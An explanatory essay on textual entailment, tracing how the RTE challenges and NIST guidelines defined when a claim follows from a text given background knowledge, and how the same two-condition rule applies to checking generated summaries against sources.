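# Textual entailment and background knowledge: when a claim follows from a source

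## What textual entailment is and why it needs background knowledge

Textual entailment is the relation between a text and a claim that a reader may infer from it. Researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language, call the text T and the claim H, for "hypothesis", and ask whether H follows from T. For example, a news sentence might describe Yoko Ono unveiling a statue of her late husband, John Lennon. A reader will conclude that Ono is Lennon's widow, although the sentence doesn't contain the word "widow". The relation runs in one direction, so someone who knows only that Ono is Lennon's widow can't infer anything about a statue. Much of the literature calls the same task natural language inference, or NLI, and researchers often use the two names interchangeably, as Poliak (2020) points out in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as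 an NLP Evaluation*.

People constantly draw such conclusions, but explaining what makes one correct is harder. Logic is the obvious place to look for an answer.

### Strict entailment

In logic, T strictly entails H when it is impossible for T to be true while H is false. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes two sources of strict entailment. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" by form alone, so the inference still holds if any other adjectives replace "tall" and "thin". "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what the words mean. With those meanings fixed, there is no possible situation in which Tom is both thin and overweight.

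Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, a philosophical study of the notion, use a very plain pair to show that this standard is too narrow:

(T) There are Algerians in Paris.

(H) There are Algerians in France.

Every reader infers H from T, but the inference is not strict. Paris could come to belong to another country, and "Paris" would still name the same city. If that happened and no Algerians lived elsewhere in France, T would be true and H false. Korman and colleagues add that a person who mistakenly thought Paris was in Italy could consistently believe T and not H.

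H follows strictly from T once we add the missing fact, "Paris is in France". K stands for background knowledge, meaning whatever the reader already knows and may use when judging. The fact about Paris is a bridging fact, an item of K that links the text to the claim.

Much respectable reasoning relies on unstated premises. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of a mathematics problem whose wording does not formally entail that the roots of an equation are 2 and 5, because it leaves out the definition of a root and the quadratic formula. The solver still deduces the answer from the problem together with things that everyone takes for granted. Some philosophers of science go further and hold that apparently looser arguments are all deductions with unstated premises. So one might hope to define textual entailment as strict entailment from the text T and background knowledge K together.

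That works for the example about the Algerians, but not in general. A reader who learns that some students managed to pass an exam will conclude that some did not. No fact about exams makes this certain; the reader concludes it because writers usually write "all" when they mean all. Strict entailment also allows conclusions that no reader would draw. A self-contradictory text cannot be true, so it strictly entails every claim. In Korman and colleagues' example, the statement that Oswego both is and is not the capital of New York strictly entails that El Paso is the capital of Texas. Adding K does not help, since extra premises never cancel a strict entailment.

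### A definition for people who label pairs

Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini gave the standard definition in the opening paper of the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), from the European research network PASCAL. They wrote that T entails H if "the meaning of H can be inferred from the meaning ...", and added the qualification "as would typically be interpreted by people". They admitted that this definition was somewhat informal and said that it assumes a common human understanding of language and common background knowledge. The Algerian example meets the definition because people typically know where Paris is and can therefore infer H from T.

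The PASCAL organizers deliberately based this definition on readers' judgments rather than on logic. They called it operational, meaning that it matches the criteria they gave to the annotators, the people who read and label each pair. A definition based on possible worlds would have required someone to explain to annotators how their everyday judgments related to it. With the operational definition, annotators could simply read and judge, much as evaluators of question-answering systems already did when they decided whether a passage supported an answer. The organizers left the relationship between their notion and logical consequence outside the scope of their paper. They expected most of the work to lie in recognizing different wordings of the same meaning, and little of it in subtle points of logic.

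They also expected the definition to change, and within months it did. Bar-Haim (2005), in *The Second PASCAL RTE Challenge*, a call for participants, gave the version that later work mostly follows, in which entailment holds when, typically, "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". Dagan, Dolan and colleagues (2009), in *Recognizing textual entailment*, wrote "most probably true" instead. The definition still assumed common background knowledge. It now included likelihood, which annotators had already applied under the 2005 guidelines by accepting inferences that were very probable but not certain. It was also now based on what people would infer rather than what they can infer. Korman and colleagues later proposed a third version, based on what a reader would be justified in inferring.

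Arkoudas and Batzoglou call a definition of this kind "entailment by democracy". Its weakness is that it describes what people take to follow and gives no basis for telling them they are wrong. Psychologists have documented many fallacies to which most people, including experts, are prone, so a program could score well by reproducing its annotators' fallacies. Choosing the annotators carefully can reduce this worry. In a 2006 paper that Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote, Christopher Manning asked for judges who are "awake, careful, moderately intelligent and informed", though not for professional semanticists, and he wanted them to use whatever knowledge of the world they usually bring to reading. This is probably good enough for comparing programs with ordinary readers. It is less clearly good enough for deciding that a source supports a claim, because "informed" covers a great deal.

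### What the RTE challenges were for

Dagan, Glickman and Magnini wrote their definition for the Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of contests that began in 2005. Research groups received pairs consisting of a short text and a claim, and their programs had to decide whether each text entailed its claim. The organizers then compared the programs' answers with the annotators' labels.

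The same meaning can be worded in many ways, and nearly every program that works with language has to handle this. In 2005 each research area did so in its own way and measured success by its own application, so methods were hard to compare and researchers in one area might never hear of a useful technique from another. Researchers on syntax, by contrast, had common tasks that weren't tied to a particular application. The RTE organizers wanted the same for inference, and they argued that the needs of quite different applications can be expressed as one question about T and H.

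In question answering, a program finds a passage that may contain the answer. If the question is what Peugeot manufactures, it might find a report of Chrétien's visit to Peugeot's newly renovated car factory. The program combines the question and the candidate answer into a statement, "Peugeot manufactures cars", and then has to decide whether the passage entails it. Information extraction collects facts of a fixed type, such as killings of civilians, from a body of documents. A sentence in which guerrillas kill a peasant in the city of Flores should yield the claim that guerrillas killed a civilian. In summarization across several documents, a sentence is redundant and can be removed if other sentences in the summary already entail it.

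These cases require background knowledge, though none of them looks like a test of it. The reader of the Peugeot passage assumes that a company with a car factory makes cars there. The guerrilla example depends on peasants being civilians, which they usually are.

For the first challenge, the annotators gathered pairs from seven such settings, and entailment held in half of the pairs. The seventeen submissions were between 50 and 60 percent accurate, while guessing would have given 50 percent.

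A textbook chapter also titled *Recognizing Textual Entailment* uses a made-up example to show how many steps a reader takes without noticing. The text reports BMI's $2 billion purchase of LexCorp, an employee-owned, Houston-based company. One claim to check against the text is that BMI acquired an American company. To accept it, a reader has to match "company" with LexCorp, get from "Houston-based" to "American", recognize that the noun "purchase" reports an act of buying, and see that the buyer in a purchase is the one who acquires. Most of this is knowledge of English, but getting from "Houston-based" to "American" takes knowledge of the world that the text doesn't supply, namely that Houston is in the United States.

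The same text shows why organizers of later challenges split the negative answers into two kinds. The text contradicts the claim that BMI paid $3.4 billion. It neither supports nor contradicts the claim that BMI itself belongs to its employees, so that claim is labeled "unknown" (or "neutral" in other papers). Several annotators settle the label of each pair, but nobody specifies what background knowledge they need, and the data doesn't record it even though it affects the label.

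### The same relation on generated text

The contests dealt mostly with short snippets of news. Entailment now has a wider use, because language models write summaries of documents and answers with citations, and people need to check whether the output agrees with the source. Researchers call this agreement faithfulness and the unsupported parts hallucinations. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025), which Dagan co-wrote, treats detecting hallucinations as entailment in the original sense, with the source as T and a claim from the generated text as H.

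The procedure starts by splitting the generated text into small claims, because a single sentence may contain several that differ in their support. One of Eliav and colleagues' examples is a sentence with two claims, that charity can be wrong when people do it with the wrong intentions and that it can be wrong when it perpetuates dependency. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the prompt in *MaxIM* (2026), which is about training models to summarize, includes an instruction to replace pronouns such as "it" and "they" with explicit nouns. The next step is to search the source for evidence on each claim and label the claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral. The last step is to combine the labels into a verdict on the whole. Eliav and colleagues accept the sentence only if the source entails all of its parts. In the charity example, the source supports one claim but doesn't address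 the other, so the verdict is "not supported".

The program that does the labeling is a checker. Some checkers are classifiers, fairly small models whose developers trained them on many labeled pairs of text and claim. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, use one of these. They cut the source into pieces of five different sizes, from the whole document down to sixteenths, which makes at most 31 pieces. For every piece k and claim c the classifier estimates the probability that k entails c and the probability that k contradicts c. The score of the claim is then

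score(c) = max P(entailment | k, c) − max P(contradiction | k, c),

where each maximum runs over all the pieces, so that the best supporting piece and the most damaging one need not be the same. If no piece bears on the claim either way, both terms are small and the score is close to zero. A single claim with a score of zero or below is enough to flag the whole output as hallucinated.

Oukelmoun and colleagues also ran the same classifier on whole news articles and whole summaries. It caught about 52 percent of the hallucinated summaries, while the full procedure caught between 96 and 100 percent, depending on which language model did the splitting. The full procedure also raised more false alarms. Around 60 percent of the summaries it flagged contained a hallucination, compared with 83 percent when the texts were left whole. Because the full procedure split the source as well, the gain can't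 be attributed to splitting the claims alone. Still, the result fits the usual reason for splitting claims, which is that one false detail is easy to miss among many true ones.

Other checkers are LLM judges, which are large language models given the source, the claim and written instructions. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had both people and OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether cited passages supported statements written by 45 systems that answer questions with citations. The labels were full support, partial support and no support. GPT-4o's instructions included a test of whether the statement would be accurate with "according to the citation" in front of it. When the people worked without seeing the model's labels, they agreed with it on 56 percent of the items. They disagreed, for example, on the statement that Taylor Swift, as she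 matured, became less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices. The cited passage quotes a source calling her "way less naive" than before. GPT-4o chose "partial support" and the human judge chose "no support".

LLM judges now do much of this work because there is too much for people to read. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes the next year's evaluation, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini labeled the 7,961 pairs of sentence and cited document that the human assessors had not judged. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had already judged, its precision and recall were both about 0.81.

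The instructions for such judges are still close in spirit to those of 2005. The prompt for LLM judges in *FaithLens* (2025) does not require the document to support a statement explicitly, but the document should have "strongly implied" it. The prompt does not specify to whom the statement should be implied, or what knowledge that reader may use. Thakur and colleagues instruct the judge to respond based on the information in the citation, and they also do not specify what else the judge may know. This omission may be unavoidable. A judge who could use nothing from outside the source would have to reject the examples of the Algerians in France and the American company. But a judge who could use any outside knowledge would sometimes already know that the claim is true, and could then accept it whatever the source contained. Later guidelines therefore add that background knowledge alone must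 not be enough to establish the claim.

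## The two conditions: what the text adds to what is already known

The later RTE guidelines turn this addition into a rule with two conditions. NIST's *Textual Entailment Search Pilot Task Guidelines* (2009), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which helped to run the contests from 2008, keep the definition based on what a reader would infer. They then require that "text and knowledge entail H, but knowledge alone cannot entail H". With ⊢ for "entails" and ⊬ for "does not entail", the rule is

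K, T ⊢ H (the joint condition)

K ⊬ H (the background-alone condition).

The joint condition lets a reader infer a claim about Algerians in France from a text about Algerians in Paris. The background-alone condition ensures that the text plays some part in the inference. Below, ⊢ stands for strict entailment, because one can then work out exactly what the rule implies. Claims that are only very likely given T and K raise much the same difficulties, and some additional ones.

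Without the background-alone condition, every sentence would entail a claim that K alone entails. In NIST's pilot task, programs received a claim and ten news articles on one topic, and had to find every sentence in the articles that entailed the claim. If K alone entailed the claim, a program would have to return every sentence in all ten articles, including fragments such as "On the net:", which NIST wanted marked as entailing nothing. Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues report in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that people accepted only 810 of the 20,104 pairs of sentence and claim in the development data.

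### Where the rule came from

The 2005 definition set no limit on what background knowledge could do. The 2008 contest's definition, as Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues give it in *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, requires that a reader can infer H "on the basis of the content of T". This suggests that the text must contribute something, but doesn't make that a separate condition. Dagan, Roth and Zanzotto had already taught both conditions in *Textual Entailment*, a tutorial at the 2007 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Magnini, Cabrio and colleagues (2008) reproduced the slide in *Semantic Knowledge for Textual Entailment*. The slide includes a warning that programs are not supposed to validate the claim regardless of the text, for example by searching for it on the web. Its example pairs a text in which GPS "was incubated in the mind of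 Ivan Getting" with the claim that Getting invented GPS. A web search might well settle who invented GPS, but the program was supposed to infer the claim from "incubated".

In 2009 the rule appeared in the guidelines for the pilot task and, more bluntly, in NIST's *RTE-5 Main Task Guidelines* (2009), which tell annotators to judge text and common knowledge together and never to rely on common knowledge alone. NIST's *Main Task and Novelty Detection Subtask Task Guidelines* (2011) repeat the pilot's wording almost exactly, including a slip in the pilot guidelines' appendix, which says that knowledge alone "cannot not entail" H.

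Choi (2015), in course slides titled *Textual Entailment* and adapted from Dagan, Roth and others, justifies the rule with facts that change, such as who is president of the United States. A program with a stored list of presidents could accept a claim about the current one whatever the article said, and the list might be out of date. This is a good reason, but it does not cover fixed facts such as the year of the first moon landing, where NIST does not let annotators rely on background knowledge alone either. The textbook chapter that gave the LexCorp example says more generally that background knowledge may augment the text but may not replace it. In its example, a program has picked up a film star's nationality from Wikipedia. If the text contains no evidence of the nationality, the right label for a claim about it is "not entailed", even though the claim is true.

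### Four cases

The text (T) may be enough to establish the claim by itself, T may need background knowledge (K), K may be enough by itself, or the two together may still not be enough. NIST's guidelines contain an example of each case.

| What suffices | Text | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| T alone | Thousands of people had to leave their pets behind when they evacuated New Orleans. | People had to leave their pets behind when they evacuated New Orleans. | entailed |
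| T with K | A crowd gathers at "the receding edge of the Exit Glacier" in Alaska. | The ice is melting in the Arctic. | entailed |
| K alone | A speaker warns that this time "the problem is man-made". | The ice is melting in the Antarctic. | not entailed |
| Neither | The trial "is expected to start on December 16". | The novelist Orhan Pamuk went to court on December 16, 2005. | not entailed |

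The sentence about the pets requires no knowledge beyond English. NIST counts knowledge of the language as part of K, along with knowledge of the world and of what the words in a sentence refer to. Taken strictly, this means no text is ever enough by itself, so it is more natural to treat knowing English as part of reading T.

The glacier example needs two bridging facts, that Alaska is in the Arctic and that a glacier's edge recedes because its ice melts. The first is only partly true. Northern Alaska is in the Arctic, but the Exit Glacier is near the state's southern coast, more than 400 miles south of the Arctic Circle. This doesn't affect the formal rule, which requires K to contain the bridging fact but doesn't require the fact to be true.

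In the Antarctic example, knowing what "the problem" refers to is enough to establish the claim. A reader who has followed the article knows that it is the melting of the Antarctic ice, so the rest of the sentence, about who is to blame, adds nothing to the claim. NIST has a clearer example: "Rising air and ocean temperatures have been cited." A reader knows from the context that someone cited them as a cause of shrinking ice in the Arctic. The sentence entails that high temperatures shrink the Arctic ice, because the temperatures come from the sentence itself, but it does not entail the weaker claim that the ice is melting in the Arctic, because the context had already supplied that.

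In the Pamuk example, the text does not establish that the trial started on the 16th, because courts often postpone trials. The annotators knew from another article that it did start then, but NIST told them not to use that article. Using it directly would not have changed the label, since the pair would have moved from "neither" to "K alone". The risk was that hindsight would persuade an annotator that trial dates are reliable, which would have made the pair a case of T with K and changed the label. NIST therefore asks annotators to rely on ordinary beliefs about how predictable such events are.

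A single fact in K can determine where a pair belongs. In an example from NIST's main task, the text is about the capsule from Gus Grissom's 1961 space flight, which a salvage team recovered on the 30th anniversary of the first moon landing. The claim is that people first touched the moon in 1969. NIST labels the pair "unknown" because readers know the year of the landing but can't get it from the text. But the recovery took place in 1999, and a reader who knew that and had forgotten the year of the landing could subtract 30 to get 1969. For this reader, K entails the claim only when combined with T. The label is right for most readers only because many people know when the landing was and hardly anyone knows when the capsule was recovered.

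### True regardless of the text, or known regardless of it

NIST explains the background-alone condition by saying that nobody may "validate H's truth regardless of T". In *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, an overview of the 2011 contest, Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues word it slightly differently: "H is not entailed if H is true regardless of T." Read literally, the second wording is about whether the claim is true, while K ⊬ H is about what a reader could establish without the text.

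The difference matters because, if we take the gloss to be about truth, hardly any text entails a true claim, and textual entailment is left mainly for false ones. One claim in the 2011 data is that Lance Armstrong is a Tour de France winner, and one of the texts is a news agency sentence from 2005 that calls him a "seven-time Tour de France winner". Armstrong still held all seven titles in 2011, and would have held them whatever the agency had written, so on this reading the sentence doesn't entail the claim. The same problem affects most reports, since a report very rarely makes its own content true. Seven men were aboard the Russian mini-submarine AS-28 when it became trapped on the seabed in 2005, and there would have been seven even if no newspaper had reported it.

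The gloss about truth also allows pairs that the rule should reject. Suppose a reader wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the text is about rainfall in Queensland. K contains the false belief, so K and T together entail that Sydney is the capital. Because the claim is false, it isn't true regardless of the text, so the gloss about truth gives no reason to reject the pair. We would then have to say that the text about rainfall supports the false claim. On the reading about knowledge, the pair fails, as it should, because K alone entails the claim.

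So the rule has to be read as being about knowledge, as the formula is. Bentivogli and colleagues presumably meant it this way, since their preceding sentence is about what prior knowledge entails. The year after the contest, cycling's governing body stripped Armstrong of the titles. This changed whether the claim was true and, before long, what most people believed about it, but the sentence from 2005 stayed the same.

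### A text that states what everyone knows

The Armstrong example is also a problem for the reading about knowledge. In 2011, almost everyone who followed the news knew that Armstrong had won the Tour.

1. The sentence calls Armstrong a seven-time winner, so T ⊢ H.
2. Adding premises doesn't cancel this, so K, T ⊢ H, and the joint condition holds.
3. H is common knowledge, so K ⊢ H.
4. The background-alone condition fails, and T does not textually entail H.

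The rule applies even when T and H are the same sentence, so a text that consists of a well-known fact does not entail that fact. The better known a fact is, the harder it is for any source to support it under the rule.

No annotator judged this way. In the guidelines that contain the rule, NIST illustrates the task with the Armstrong claim and labels all five sentences listed with it "yes". In the 2009 data, a passage that calls *The Grapes of Wrath* "Steinbeck's epic novel" entails that Steinbeck wrote it. In the 2008 data, a text in which the Dalai Lama asks Tibetans to end protests against the Beijing Olympics entails that China hosts Olympic Games, which almost everyone already knew in 2008. The organizers of both contests kept a pair only if three annotators agreed on it, so these labels weren't one person's oversights.

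The wording in the appendix to NIST's guidelines fits these labels better. There, T entails H if the two conditions hold "for certain knowledge" that the reader can bring in. K can then be just part of what the reader knows, as long as that part yields H when combined with T but not on its own. For the Steinbeck passage, knowledge of English is enough. This version is close to an obvious repair, which is to remove H from K and check whether T and the rest of K yield it.

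Taking a belief out is harder than it sounds. Deleting the sentence "China hosts the Olympic Games" from a list of beliefs achieves nothing if other beliefs on the list still entail it. Logicians call the operation belief contraction. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson gave the standard theory of it in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), the paper from which the modern logic of belief revision grew. If K ÷ H is what remains of K after one has given up H and whatever else has to go with it, the repaired rule is

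K ÷ H, T ⊢ H.

The background-alone condition no longer has to be stated separately, because K ÷ H by construction doesn't entail H (unless H is a logical truth, which contraction can't remove). If K didn't entail H in the first place, contraction leaves K unchanged, so the repaired rule agrees with the old one.

However, there is usually more than one way to carry out the contraction, and the choice can decide the label. Suppose a reader in 2008 knows that Beijing is hosting the Games and that Beijing is in China. Together these entail that China is hosting them, so the reader has to give up at least one of the two. If the reader gives up the first, the text restores it by mentioning the Beijing Olympics, and the claim follows because the reader still knows that Beijing is in China. If the reader gives up Beijing's location instead, the claim no longer follows, although the Dalai Lama's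 mention of relations with China is a hint.

Logic does not determine which belief to drop, and simple general policies work badly. If we give up as little as possible, for example, then for any text, either the text or its denial will count as support for the claim. Anyone who believes H is committed to "if T then H" for every T, since in logic such a conditional is false only when T is true and H is false. Someone who believes that China hosts the Games is thus committed to both "if British food prices fell, China hosts the Games" and "if British food prices did not fall, China hosts the Games". A contraction that removes as little as possible will keep one of these conditionals, because the only reason to drop either is that keeping it would bring H back, and it can do that only when the other is still there. Whichever conditional remains, its "if" clause will then count as support for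 the claim.

The opposite policy is to give up every belief that any of these minimal contractions would give up. This removes the strange conditionals, but also the useful bridging facts. The remaining beliefs, together with T, entail H only if T strictly entails H by itself. The Steinbeck passage would still pass, but the text about the Beijing Olympics would fail, as would any other text that relies on K.

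Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson therefore look for something in between, which requires a preference among beliefs. In later work, Gärdenfors and Makinson rank beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how reluctant a person would be to give each one up. This gives the intended result for Beijing, because people would give up a belief about the venue of a sporting event before a belief about which country Beijing is in. They would also give up the conditional about food prices, since their only reason to believe it is that they believe its second half. In practice, an annotator probably imagines a reader with ordinary knowledge who has not heard the fact in question. That is a contraction guided by entrenchment, although different annotators may well imagine slightly different readers.

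### Known facts joined with "and"

The rule can also be too generous. Suppose the text properly supports a claim C, so that K, T ⊢ C and K ⊬ C, and let F be a fact that everybody knows. The compound "C and F" then meets both conditions. K with T entails it, because K with T entails C and K entails F. K alone does not entail it, because K does not entail C. Under the rule, a report of seven crew members aboard the AS-28 would therefore support the claim that seven people were aboard and Moscow is the capital of Russia.

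In ordinary prose, the extra fact is less visible because it comes in a relative clause or a title. A summary might call *The Grapes of Wrath* a novel by the Nobel laureate John Steinbeck when the source never mentions the prize. The source supports the authorship and the reader already knows about the prize, so the sentence as a whole passes.

Under a rule in NIST's main task, a claim is not entailed if it "includes parts that cannot be inferred from the text". This rule excludes the compound only if annotators apply the background-alone condition to each part separately, because in one sense the known part *can* be inferred, since T and K together entail it. When the parts are checked separately, C passes and F fails, which shows that the text supports only half of the sentence.

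This is a reason for judging single claims that has nothing to do with false details slipping past a checker. Organizers were already splitting sentences in 2011. Bentivogli and colleagues describe how they took sentences from machine-written summaries, divided those that contained several pieces of information, and rephrased each piece so that it could stand alone. One sentence described Martha Stewart, the businesswoman, as about to get out of prison and as having apparently undergone a makeover on the cover of the latest *Newsweek*. It became four claims:

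- Stewart is about to get out of Alderson Federal Prison Camp.
- Stewart seems to have undergone a makeover on the cover of the latest *Newsweek*.
- Stewart seems to have undergone a makeover.
- Stewart was on the cover of the latest *Newsweek*.

Two of these show how splitting can change the meaning of a claim that depends on its context. In the first, the organizers replaced "prison" with the name of the prison, which they took from elsewhere in the source. The claim can now stand alone, but it is more specific than the original sentence, so a text that mentions only Stewart's release from prison supports the original wording but not the new one. The third claim lost the phrase "on the cover", so it suggests that Stewart herself looked different. The makeover was only on the *Newsweek* cover, a photo illustration that set her head on a model's body.

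Some sentences can't be split into separate claims. Choi contrasts "Jake and Jill ran up the hill", which entails that Jake ran up the hill, with "Jake and Jill met on the hill", from which nobody can extract "Jake met on the hill". Words that connect two statements are a more serious problem, because the connection is itself a claim and splitting the sentence can lose it. If a summary contains the sentence "The minister resigned because the audit found fraud", a checker may find support for the resignation and the fraud, and approve the sentence even though the source doesn't connect the two.

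Oddly, a sentence can also fail because it states a bridging fact that a reader is allowed to assume. From the text about LexCorp, a reader may conclude that BMI acquired an American company, using the fact that Houston is in the United States. Suppose a writer spells this out: "BMI acquired LexCorp, which is based in Houston, a city in the United States." When the sentence is split, one piece is that Houston is a city in the United States. K alone entails this piece, so it fails, and if every piece has to pass, as in the procedure of Eliav and colleagues, the whole sentence fails. A checker could avoid this by marking such pieces as "known" and leaving them out of the verdict, but it would need a label that the usual three-way scheme doesn't have.

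### When the background already holds "if T then H"

Neither contraction nor splitting affects one kind of case. In another of NIST's examples, the text is that the second flight of the Airbus A380 was absolutely successful, and the claim is that the aircraft flew its maiden test flight. NIST writes the background knowledge as a conditional: if the aircraft made a second flight, it also made a first. This implies the claim only when combined with T, because on its own it leaves open whether the A380 ever flew. The label is "entailed", and surely no one would object.

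But an inference of this form can use any conditional. Suppose a company insider knows that the board meets on a Sunday only when it is about to file for bankruptcy. The text is a one-line notice that the board will meet on Sunday, and the insider concludes that the company is about to file for bankruptcy. Both conditions hold, as they do for the Airbus. K alone doesn't entail the claim, since the board might not have been meeting, but K and T together do. Yet the notice supplies only the day of a meeting, and everything about bankruptcy comes from the insider. Most people would hesitate to cite the notice as a source for the claim.

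Many useful inferences fall between these two. A doctor reads in a laboratory report that a patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, is 9 percent, and concludes that the patient has diabetes. The doctor relies on a conditional that most patients don't know: if a person's HbA1c is 6.5 percent or higher, that person has diabetes. Nearly all of the medical content of the conclusion is in that conditional, but we would probably still accept that the report supports the diagnosis.

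The rule requires only that the text contribute something, however little, and in all three cases it does. The probabilistic version from the 2007 tutorial, which requires the text to make the claim more likely than it was before, does not help, because the notice makes bankruptcy much more likely for the insider. Excluding conditionals that a reader believes only because they already believe H, like the one about food prices and the Olympics, does help, but it does not exclude the insider's case, because the insider has good independent grounds for the rule about Sundays.

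### The same problem in the theory of confirmation

Philosophers of science have struggled with a rule of this shape for a long time. On the hypothetico-deductive account of confirmation, scientists test a theory by deducing a prediction from it and checking whether the prediction comes true. An observation E confirms a theory A, given background knowledge K, when

K, A ⊢ E and K ⊬ E.

These are the same two conditions, with the theory replacing the text and the observation replacing the claim. The usual account also requires A to be consistent with K, and the RTE rule would benefit from the same requirement. If a text places Paris in Italy and K places it in France, the two together strictly entail every claim, as the contradiction about Oswego did. A reader would again need belief contraction, giving up one of the conflicting beliefs before inferring anything.

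The best-known objection to the account is that evidence for a theory also confirms that theory combined with an irrelevant statement. If the theory that planets move in ellipses entails where Mars will be tonight, then so does the theory that planets move in ellipses and the moon is made of cheese. Observing Mars in the predicted place therefore confirms the compound theory too. The parallel with "C and F" is close but not exact, because the compound is a premise in the scientific case and the conclusion in textual entailment. Any statement, however absurd, can be added to the premises without breaking the deduction, but under the RTE rule a statement added to the conclusion must itself follow from T and K. In both cases, though, a compound gets credit for evidence that bears on only one of its parts.

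Clark Glymour argued in a 1980 paper, *Hypothetico-Deductivism Is Hopeless*, that no simple fix would save the account. Part of his argument uses the conditional just described. If E is true, then "if A then E" is true for any theory A, and with this conditional as background, A entails E while the background alone normally doesn't. Every true observation would then confirm practically every theory, relative to some true background. For texts, this means that it is not enough for K to be true, because if any true statement may serve as background, any text supports any true claim.

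Glymour's own proposal, which he called bootstrapping, also requires that the hypothesis could have failed the test. Scientists use the evidence and the rest of the theory to calculate an instance of the hypothesis, and the same calculation must be able to produce a counterexample from other possible evidence. For texts, the corresponding requirement is that a different text could have counted against the claim. A different report could have given six as the number of people aboard the AS-28, but no report about a submarine would have counted against the claim that Moscow is the capital of Russia. David Christensen soon showed that irrelevant hypotheses could still pass Glymour's test, and Glymour revised it.

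In *Relevant Deduction* (1991), Gerhard Schurz proposed a substitution test for which parts of a deduction are irrelevant. An expression is irrelevant if the deduction remains valid whatever expression of the same grammatical kind replaces it. In the deduction about Mars, one can replace "made of cheese" with anything, so that conjunct is irrelevant and receives no confirmation. When we deduce that Moscow is the capital of Russia from K and the report on the submarine, every word of the report is also irrelevant.

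To apply this to compounds, one must first know what their parts are, and logic alone allows too many. Any claim C is equivalent to "C or F, and C or not F". If F is a known fact, K entails "C or F" without any text. So if "C or F" counts as a part of C, every claim has a part that fails the background-alone condition, and judging claims part by part would reject them all. Schurz's test excludes "C or F" as a part because F plays no role in deducing it from C. Ken Gemes, in papers from 1993 onwards, reached a similar result by defining content. Roughly, a consequence of a claim is part of its content only if the claim entails nothing stronger in the same vocabulary as that consequence. "C or F" fails because C is stronger and uses no new words. Gemes then lets an observation confirm only the axioms needed to deduce it, once the theory is written as a natural list of separate axioms.

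These definitions apply to formulas, where it is clear what the expressions are and what can be substituted for them. With English sentences, someone must first decide what the separate claims are, and that step went slightly wrong in the Martha Stewart example. Neither definition rules out the insider's deduction from the notice about the Sunday meeting. It uses the whole text and the whole conditional, and no expression in its conclusion is superfluous. By every test of relevance, it is as good as the inference about the Airbus. If something is wrong with it, the mistake must be including that conditional in K.

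## What a reader would infer, may infer, and how surely

So far, ⊢ has stood for strict entailment. Under the standard definition, however, T entails H if a typical reader of T would infer that H is most likely true. Korman and colleagues agree that the definition should be about readers, but they revise its details one at a time, each in response to a counterexample.

### Inferring from what the text states

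Their first counterexample is this pair:

(T) Lions are dangerous.

(H) I am reading something right now.

Anyone who reads T can correctly conclude H. The same is true of any other text, so under the standard definition every text would entail H. But the reader's evidence for H is the act of reading, not what T says about lions. Korman and colleagues therefore require the reader to infer H *from T*.

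This is still too loose. Most people who read "All your base are belong to us", a line from the bad English translation of a Japanese video game, infer from the text, or at least from its grammar, that its author is not a native speaker of English. The second repair is to require that the inference start from the proposition that T expresses, meaning what T states about the world. A correct translation would express the same proposition and give no clue to the author's native language.

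If only the proposition counts, as in the second repair, the reader can't use the writer's choice of words as evidence. Korman and colleagues don't discuss this difficulty, but it affects one of their own examples. They count it as an advantage of definitions based on readers that "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" entails that some passengers died. That inference depends on the writer's choice of words, as do the earlier inference about the students who passed the exam and the one about the video game.

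One could reply that the proposition includes whatever the writer means to convey. Korman and colleagues do use the term this broadly for sarcasm, taking "Bill is so responsible" to express the proposition that Bill is irresponsible. It is probably better to separate what a writer wants readers to conclude from what the writer reveals by accident. The writer of "most" relies on readers to conclude that some passengers died, while the game's translator wasn't trying to tell anyone about their English.

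The original definition in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005) already had both repairs, because it requires that the meaning of H can be inferred from the meaning of T. Korman and colleagues reject it because of the word "can", since a confused person can infer from "Tom is from Paris" that Tom is from Italy. This seems a little unfair, because "can be inferred" normally means "can correctly be inferred". Their better objection is that a mathematician can correctly infer a deep theorem from a few axioms, but nobody would want a page with the axioms to count as textual support for the theorem.

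### Inferences that readers miss or get wrong

"Would infer" avoids the deep theorem, but it also excludes inferences that are easy and correct. Suppose the text is that Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath, and the claim is that he does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing. The text clearly supports the claim, but a typical reader would not infer it, because most people have never heard of ablutophobia. The third repair requires only that the reader would be *justified* in making the inference, meaning roughly that it would be reasonable given everything the reader knows.

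A smaller change would also handle the bath example. The definition could refer to a person who reads both T and H and therefore has the question in mind. Korman and colleagues credit this idea to a referee and suggest that Dagan's group may have meant it. The change fits what annotators do, since they always see H.

However, it does not answer Arkoudas and Batzoglou's objection that people commonly accept fallacies. Many readers can go wrong even with the claim in front of them. For example, a text may say that one person in 1,000 has a certain disease, that a test for it comes out positive for 5 percent of healthy people, and that Ms. Jones has tested positive. The claim is that Ms. Jones most likely has the disease. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues put a question like this to 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School, and just under half answered that the chance of disease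 was 95 percent. It is actually about 2 percent, because among 1,000 people about 50 healthy ones will test positive and only one will be ill. A text like this could therefore entail a claim that it makes very unlikely if entailment depends on what readers would infer, but not if it depends on what they would be justified in inferring.

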